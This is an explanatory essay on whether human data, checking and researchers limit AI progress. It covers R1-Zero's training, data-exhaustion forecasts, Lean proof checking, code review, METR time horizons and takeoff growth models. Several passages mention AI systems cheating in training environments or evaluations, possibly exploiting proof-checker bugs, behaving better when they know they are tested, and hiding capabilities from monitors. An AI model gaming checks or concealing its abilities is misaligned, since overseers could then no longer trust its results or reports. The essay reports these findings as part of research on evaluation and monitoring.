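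They tested the alternative with R1-Zero, an experimental model that came before R1. It started as a language model trained on ordinary text, and DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions. For each question, it wrote 16 answers. A simple program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the right format. The training method then compared each reward r with the others in its group:

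advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

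During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When it answered each exam question 16 times and took the most common answer, it scored 86.7 percent. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the checking program graded about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed 44 years to grade them.

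R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and did poorly at tasks such as writing. To fix this, DeepSeek brought back human annotators to rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1 on these examples first, then alternated between checkable rewards and further examples, and added the AI ratings in the final stage. The table gives scores in percent from Guo and colleagues.

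| Test | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | Before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The conversational examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline in mathematics to the small number of examples. The later work barely raised the mathematics score above R1-Zero's and helped most with open-ended requests, especially in the final stage. But an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, the benchmark for open-ended requests, and DeepSeek had used that benchmark's instructions when DeepSeek-V3 rated the training pairs. Some of the gain may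 therefore reflect what AI judges rate highly rather than what users want.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. People still supplied many of the questions, including the 26,000 maths problems, which came from exams and competitions. DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not easily check them. For 7,655 programming problems without public tests, a model wrote the tests, and DeepSeek screened those tests using correct and incorrect solutions.

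Later research has tried to remove these inputs too. *LongZero* (2026) describes two lines of work. One uses no known answers and rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, or for being confident. The other removes human questions, as in Absolute Zero, where the model invents its own tasks and a computer checks its solutions by running code. *LongZero* extends this second approach to long documents, which the model also writes. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play with checkable rewards to long tasks. In *J-Zero* (2026), the models set the tasks, solve them and judge the results.

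If a model usually makes the same mistake, majority voting rewards it for that mistake. Running code avoids this, but only for tasks whose solutions a computer can test. "Zero data" in these papers also means something weaker than it did for AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. R1-Zero and similar models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Forecasts that text would run out

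The best-known forecast of a data shortage is about that writing. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated when developers would have used all of it by comparing how much text exists with how much developers would want.

For demand, they extended the past growth of training datasets and also made a separate projection from computing power. The 2024 version of the paper bases this projection on two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, where a token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 of a word. The most efficient balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the total number of operations, the amount of text needed, in tokens, is

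D = √(20C / 6)

A developer with 100 times as much computing power therefore wants ten times as much text. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens.

In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the supply of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better web pages, was between 4.6 and 17 trillion words. This supply was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, while the largest datasets were growing by more than 50 percent. The researchers concluded that developers would probably exhaust the supply before 2026.

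Two years later, in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised their estimate of usable text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The median date for using it all moved to 2028, with an 80 percent chance of a date between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose because of other researchers' findings, not because people had suddenly written much more. Those researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and papers, which increased the stock fivefold, and that a model could be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which increased it by a further two to five times. The first forecast had treated the kind of text that training needed as fixed.

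The date could also be earlier than 2028. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027, or in 2025 if they used 100 times the recommended number.

By late 2026, the date in the first forecast had passed without an obvious slowdown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that took them seconds in 2023. The revised forecast can't be judged yet because its range has only just begun, and it is hard to test because companies often don't disclose how much text their largest models use. Without those figures, outsiders also can't settle whether human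 data has already run out or peaked, as Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever have claimed and OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes.

Running out of new text would not necessarily stop progress. Silicon Canals interprets the forecast as "diminishing novelty" rather than a hard deadline. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could train larger models on the same text and, before progress levelled off, gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more computing power. They expected developers to find other sources of data before text became a serious limit. Chan and colleagues, however, expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, though they note that mathematics and coding already rely on other kinds of data.

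### Substitutes for human text

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying 10 million people to write eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly, and would seriously violate people's privacy.

Language models can produce text on this scale much more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, about half as many as those 10 million writers. But a model trained on model-written text can lose information about how people write. If developers keep training new models on the output of earlier ones, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing human text into the training data reduces the damage.

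Checking model-written data also helps, because developers can discard a program that fails its tests before another model learns from it. Such data has therefore worked best in mathematics, programming and games. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether it would work as well for ordinary writing, where nobody has an easy way to test quality.

Cunningham and colleagues cite some papers predicting that a lack of high-quality data will hold back AI, and one arguing that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the data they have. If that argument is right, the number of tokens needed for a given ability will keep falling, and an estimate based on today's requirement will put the data shortage too early.

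### Spending on expert data

AI companies still pay for data supplied by people, which suggests that their systems still need it. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, reports rough estimates that AI companies would spend over $10 billion on training data that year, with about five companies accounting for nearly all of it. The estimates come from investors and people in the industry, and there are no good statistics. According to the article, much of the recent improvement in models came from small datasets made to order by experts in fields such as programming and finance.

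The work of supplying data to AI systems has changed a great deal since ImageNet. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a move from simple labelling by contractors in poorer countries to well-paid work by professionals. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, says AI companies need thousands of experts to judge answers, write preference data, look for dangerous behaviour and build training environments. A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of an office program, in which an AI system attempts a task and software checks the result. According to AllMind, Anthropic reportedly considered spending more than $1 billion on these environments. Some people in the industry doubt that they will scale well, partly because models find ways to cheat in them.

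Contrary Research's *Surge AI* says one supplier has more than a million labellers and experts, and that human data work "has changed, but never disappeared". Its investor readers may want to believe this market will last, but the spending suggests the claim is true so far.

Companies can spend heavily on experts even when each unit of training needs much less human work. Once an expert has written a task and a way to check it, a model can attempt the task thousands of times without supervision. This makes each hour of the expert's work more valuable, so companies buy more hours, much as doctors ordered more scans when reading them became faster. A forecaster who applied the human hours per answer of 2022 to today's volume of training would have predicted an impossible wage bill, but it would also have been wrong to expect checkable rewards to end the need for experts, since the market for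 their work is worth billions.

The spending on data also does not prove that data is the bottleneck. In 2024, when companies spent far more on computing power than on data, Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the limit. In 2025, the $10 billion spent on data was still a small fraction of what the industry spent on computing.

### Biology and other slow feedback

The methods that replaced human solutions in mathematics depend on checking answers quickly and cheaply. Chan and colleagues think these methods are well suited to AI research itself, but are less sure about fields such as biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. A computer can grade thousands of maths answers in the time it takes to grow one cell culture, and the experiment may still give an unclear result.

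People cannot fill this gap indefinitely by writing more examples. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world. The pace of those experiments could then limit progress, even if no person had to supply data.

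## People who check proofs, code and AI systems

AI can now produce proofs and programs far faster than people can read them, so the people who check them may become the next scarce input. An evaluator is any person or system that judges whether work is correct or how capable an AI system is. Evaluators include mathematicians who referee each other's papers, engineers who review each other's code, and researchers who test new AI models.

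Whether evaluators hold back progress depends on how much longer a person needs to check work as it gets larger. Longer programs take longer to read. A formal proof can run to millions of lines without taking a person longer to check, because the person reads only the theorem statement and a computer checks the rest.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls it the most popular such system among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, which mathematicians can cite in new proofs instead of proving them again.

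An even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. A proof that their sum is even must supply a whole number whose double is 2m + 2n. It supplies m + n and cites the rule in Lean's library that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean expands the proof into a complete record of such steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if a basic rule or an earlier result allows it.

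Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and regardless of how many wrong attempts came first. Only the kernel has to be correct, but any one program can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several checkers written by different people.

Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem.

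### Writing formal proofs by hand and by AI

For years the scarce input for computer-checked proofs was people who could translate an ordinary proof into a form the computer could check. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Hales, its formal proof took about 20 work-years and contains about 500,000 lines, or about 25,000 lines per work-year.

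In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At the Kepler rate, this would have taken people 520 work-years. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because AI-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary. A formal proof by the company Math Inc. about packing spheres in 24 dimensions was later cut from 500,000 lines to 200,000. But even if nine in ten lines of the Fermat proof were unnecessary, the rest would have taken people about 52 work-years.

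Anyone who used the Kepler figures to forecast how much mathematics people would formalise would have been badly wrong by 2026. Hales quotes a January 2026 paper in which J. Urban predicted that automatic formalisation "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026". By November, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers.

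### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. Those zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, a referee working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it.

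The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish. First, the formal statement had to be a correct version of the hypothesis. Second, the code had to compile, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines. Third, the theorem at the end of the code had to be the intended one, because a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have changed the theorem's meaning. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and Mathlib's definitions, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched what Alpöge's code proved. Fourth, several checkers had to accept every step.

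Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks on the day of the release, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and logged them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean's own kernel, which can use only one thread, was still running that evening. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support a construction the proof used, but the current version accepted it. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a "proof" that adds the hypothesis itself as an assumption.

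People had already done their main part of the job, which was to state the Riemann hypothesis formally and check that statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement for Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is one line of code. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. To trust the statement, a person also has to trust the definitions behind it, but these all come from Mathlib and would have been the same however long the proof was.

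### What people still check in a proof

Famous conjectures in well-studied areas are the easiest case. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily even these can be misstated. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious two-line Lean version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

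People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous, because a proof of it will compile.

Checking a statement takes longer when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions behind its statement, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern, are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system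 proved it. This is reasonable if a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but a proof offers less protection against a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

The number of statements is also growing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and three of those without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. About 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. When Xena's post appeared in November, nobody had systematically compared the papers with their code. The Riemann hypothesis attracted enough volunteers to finish in a day, but hundreds of less famous results must share the same small group of experts. Human checking could therefore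 limit how quickly mathematicians come to trust new results, even though each result needs far less of it than before.

People also have to work out why the proof works. The Lean community ends its statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. AI can prove more theorems without that explanation, because a later proof can cite a result that nobody understands. But the lack of an explanation limits what human mathematicians can learn from the result and teach to others.

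### Code review at Anthropic

Most software has no exact statement of what it must do, comparable to the statement of a theorem. Tests can show that a program gives the right output in particular cases, but they can miss mistakes, so an engineer usually reads a change before it goes into use. The engineer also looks for code that others will struggle to maintain.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become a bottleneck. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its systems. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it, and warns that review will hold back AI development if people cannot keep up with what Claude produces.

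Anthropic has already automated part of the review, with a Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

Suppose the amount of code grows by a factor v, each change is as likely as before to cause an incident, and the automated reviewer catches a share c of the bugs responsible. Then

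incidents = old number × v × (1 − c)

If the reviewer catches a third of bugs (c = 1/3), the company could add 1.5 times as much code with no more incidents than before. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that volume, incidents would rise to 5.3 times their old number, and the reviewer would have to catch seven in eight bugs to keep them level. These figures hold if new code is as risky as old code and people review each change as carefully as before, which Anthropic doubts they can keep doing.

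Catching a third of the bugs also saves no reading time if an engineer still reads every change. The same number of reviewers could handle eight times as much code only by reading one change in eight, so the software would have to clear the rest alone, as Vara's software may now do with some mammograms. Whether that would be safe depends on how well the software catches the bugs that reviewers now find. Anthropic's test did not measure this, because it used only bugs that had got past the checks in place at the time.

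Suppose people catch 80 of the 100 serious bugs in a year's code. Adding the automated reviewer would catch about 7 of the 20 they miss, leaving 13. If it replaced the people, the result would also depend on how many of the other 80 it caught, and Anthropic's finding is consistent with both a third and 95 percent. At a third, about 67 bugs would get through, more than three times as many as with people alone. At 95 percent, about 17 would get through, slightly fewer than with people alone.

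The figure may not apply to future code, even as a measure of what people miss. Anthropic's engineers wrote the code in the test, but Claude now writes most of the new code, and a Claude reviewer may overlook the same kinds of mistake that Claude makes as an author. Incidents on a chat service are also unusually visible, while a bug in a research experiment may cause no failure, only a wrong result that someone believes.

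Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the bottleneck in computer security is now fixing flaws quickly enough rather than finding them. A forecast based on the number of people who can find vulnerabilities would therefore be out of date, and one that assumes software becomes safer as fast as AI finds flaws would overlook the time needed to fix them.

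People can check some code the same way they check a proof. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Developers write a model of the program in Lean, prove that it has certain security properties, and test whether the real program behaves like the model. Breitner's con-leche is another example. People then read the property instead of the whole program, so their work no longer grows with the amount of code. This works only when someone can say exactly what the program must do, which nobody can for a request such as "make this page easier to use".

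### Paying people to measure AI

Evaluating AI models depends on people in a different way. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person.

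METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks. The typical time of those who succeed is the task's human baseline. Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

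P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50 percent when t = h. If β is 1, it is 80 percent for tasks a quarter of the horizon and 20 percent for tasks four times the horizon.

Without measurements of how long tasks take people, there is no common scale for difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that everyone knows Humanity's Last Exam is harder than the older test MMLU, but nobody can say how much harder. Measuring human times lets us compare a model that manages three-hour tasks with one from years earlier that managed two-second tasks.

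METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag attempts in which a model may have cheated. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In theory, the roughly 1,000 attempts needed for one model take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Technical failures account for some of the extra time, so faster human review alone would not shorten the process to a day.

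### When tests saturate

A test saturates when models score so high that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. They can hardly score higher, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

METR's test saturates differently. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, researchers can tell from the data that h is large, but not how large. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When the estimate stood at about 14.5 hours, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

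The test has 228 tasks, but most of them give little information about a model this strong. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, notes that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98 percent of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. METR had expanded the test in January, but it was nearly saturated again by the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February.

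The estimates have also become more sensitive to how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which might also affect the trend.

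The critique proposed adding longer tasks and asked why METR had not spent the money. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is affordable, but few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. According to a reply below the critique, collecting even an incomplete set of baselines for two groups of METR's tasks took several researcher-years. A METR employee adds that a new set of long tasks, made with the research organisation Epoch, seems to have partly saturated during development.

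*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results on new, harder tasks. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, the horizon will be about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. One human attempt at a task that long would cost at least $13,500. About 16 months after the November results, a full-time worker would need longer to complete one attempt than the horizon takes to double, so the model would be out of date before its human baseline was finished.

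This calculation treats the human input as fixed, because it assumes METR will keep timing people. METR is already looking for other methods. One option is to train AI systems to estimate how long a task would take a person, using the existing baselines to correct them. Another is to study records of AI agents' ordinary work. Forecasters could then still follow AI progress, but they could not easily extend the old trend, because many of the new measures would not be in human hours. Human baselines are also becoming less useful as a comparison, since models now usually match or beat the people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

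### People who no longer work without AI

Experiments on how much AI speeds people up have also run short of developers willing to work without it. METR timed experienced developers on tasks, choosing at random which tasks allowed AI. With the models of early 2025, AI slowed them down. A later trial suggested that newer models sped them up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster and did not want to do it without AI. The remaining tasks were those where AI helped least, so the true benefit was probably larger than the data showed. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

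METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which participants tried to make a model-training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so the experiment avoids the problem of refusals. However, it measures only how much better one model is than another, and each participant still has to work for eight hours.

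### How far AI judges can be trusted

An obvious way to save human time is to have another AI system judge the work, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1. The evidence so far on using AI to evaluate research is discouraging. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports two of METR's November findings. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

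Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR's tasks have clear rules that a program can apply, but AI agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole. An engineer might refuse to use code that passes every test.

A judge's occasional mistakes matter more when the work it judges is usually wrong. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, about 95 percent of those it accepts are correct. If only 1 in 100 is correct, as might happen with a very hard problem, that share falls to about 17 percent. A proof checker is valuable because it almost never accepts a wrong proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. With the 5 percent judge, a person would have to recheck the accepted answers.

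The judge's mistakes are hardest to detect when it shares a maker with the system it judges. Anthropic uses Claude to decide whether sessions with its programming agent, also Claude, were successful. On the most open-ended tasks, the reported success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. The reported rate r depends on the true rate q:

r = a × q + b × (1 − q)

where a is the share of real successes that the judge passes and b is the share of failures that it passes. If every session had failed, the judge would still have reported a success rate of b. Since it reported only 26 percent at the start, b could not have been much above 26 percent then. If b stayed the same, the true rate at the end was at least 68 percent, so a lenient judge cannot explain most of the increase.

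But b may have risen, because a stronger model's failures may look more convincing, especially to a judge that makes similar mistakes. Anthropic also notes that changes in the tasks can affect the figures. A session counts as successful only if the user did not have to correct the agent. This makes the measure less circular, because the judge's verdict depends partly on how people reacted, but the measure would still miss any mistake that the user missed.

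Another of Anthropic's measurements relies more heavily on the judge. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. With 129 cases, chance alone could move either figure by about eight percentage points. More cases would reduce that error but not any bias in the judge. The judge was also shown how the session ended, so it had evidence that the researcher's choice had gone badly, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. Anthropic says that this is not a fair comparison of people and models and uses it only to track progress between models. That use still assumes that the judge does not favour the style of newer models.

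Outside evaluators can reduce this circularity if they can see the evidence and publish it. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main conclusion as a doubling of the pace of progress, with no visible bottleneck to further increases. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Other researchers therefore cannot check how METR reached its conclusions and have to rely on its judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

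METR's progress report says that models are typically aware when they are being tested and behave better during tests, and that capable models may hide what they can do. METR has tried using one model to monitor another by giving agents a second task alongside their assigned one and asking the monitor to spot it. The monitor's success rate depended on the strength of both models, so a monitor that works today may need replacing whenever a stronger agent appears.

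### Human checks that people choose to keep

Human checking is unlikely to hold AI back for long when a computer can check results quickly and reliably, as in formal mathematics. People have to state the goal correctly, but the computer can then reject any number of failed attempts. Most code review and most judgements about which research is worth doing have no such check, so someone has to look at each result or accept a judge whose error rate is unknown. A forecast that treats checking as one human input will therefore underestimate the speed of progress in formal mathematics or overestimate it in open-ended research.

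People may also keep doing checks that a machine could do. A company or a law could require an engineer to approve every code change, however good automated reviewers become, much as approval rules mean that a doctor still signs off on most scans. But if an engineer has to approve eight times as many changes in the same working day, each change gets an eighth of the attention. The rule would then barely slow the work, but the engineer would catch fewer mistakes.

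## Human researchers in models of AI takeoff

People do other jobs in AI research besides checking results. A takeoff model uses equations or estimates to forecast how fast an AI takeoff would go, and it has to account for all of these jobs. Several well-known models reduce the research staff to two numbers, the number of researchers and the share of tasks that only they can do. Economists who expect decades of gradual growth and forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years often use almost the same equation, but they disagree about how fast the share of tasks only humans can do falls and whether it stops falling before it reaches zero.

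### Weak links in research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the economics of automation to research itself. In their model, technology grows faster when people and machines do more research, and slower as ideas get harder to find. With A for the level of technology and R for research output, and leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R / A^β

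If β is 1, technology that is twice as advanced needs twice as much research to keep growing at the same rate. Research consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and σ is below 1.

Suppose machines take over 90 percent of the tasks in one year and automation then stops. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling formula implies that the same researchers could produce up to 100 times as much research. Growth jumps at first, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and research output cannot rise to compensate. Growth then falls back to the rate that the growing number of researchers can support, or towards zero if that number is fixed. Aghion and colleagues conclude that a single round of automation permanently raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate.

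The result is different if automation continues. If machines take over a fraction s of the remaining tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at rate n,

long-run growth rate of A = (n + s/(1 − σ)) / β

With a fixed research staff, σ = 0.5, and β = 3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, technology grows at 6.7 percent a year indefinitely if the human-only share of tasks falls at a rate s of 10 percent a year. If the share is frozen, s is zero and growth dies out. People remain in the process in both cases, but when the share keeps falling, the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks and spend more time on each.

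Jones and Tonetti use their weak-links argument to warn how much people could limit growth if the human role stays fixed. At their σ of 0.3, US output would rise by less than 20 percent if AI did all the work that cognitive workers now do, which they take to be a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Research also has weak links. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If some tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

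Full automation might not be enough either. Aghion and colleagues note that some essential processes face physical limits, such as the maximum efficiency of a power station. They add that good ideas may become scarce for any researcher, human or machine. They compare research to fishing, and say AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which the human-only share falls. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in US private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030, and modeled incomes become infinite before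 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Each version of the model has three possible endings: 3 percent of tasks stay with people forever, the human-only share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do every task. In the slow version, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a forecaster working on that timescale does not need to know whether the last few percent of tasks will ever be automated.

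The speed of automation matters much more. When the share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually explodes if

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3% > 1

Here x is the initial yearly rate at which the human-only share shrinks, 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve, and 3 percent is the economy's initial growth rate. At σ = 0.3, the dividing line is an x of about 1.75 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti set x at 1.7 percent in the slow version and 4 percent in the fast one.

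Weak links slow growth for a long time in this model, though they do not always stop it. But the model covers the whole economy, including nursing and construction. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the share of its tasks that only humans can do could fall much faster.

### METR's simple model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI research and development. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote it in about 15 hours and gave it only eight parameters. With S for software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computing power,

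growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^a × C^c / S^β

L is the number of human researchers, f is the automated share of tasks, and C is computing power. METR sets σ to zero, as in Amdahl's law, and assumes that the tasks AI can do are never the bottleneck. Each remaining task then gets L/(1 − f) of human labour.

The exponents a and c determine how much progress depends on labour and computing power, respectively. METR gives labour between 12 and 35 percent of the combined weight, which puts a between about 0.1 and 0.35. The table shows the effect of automation with the number of people and computing power held fixed.

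| Automated share f | Labour per remaining task | Research output if a = 0.1 | Research output if a = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.07× | 1.3× |
| 0.9 | 10× | 1.3× | 2.2× |
| 0.99 | 100× | 1.6× | 5× |

Going from 90 to 99 percent automation helps as much as going from zero to 90 percent, because each step cuts the tasks left to people by a factor of ten. But even a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research at most five times as fast, since extra labour adds little without more computing power.

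The automated share follows an S-shaped curve:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

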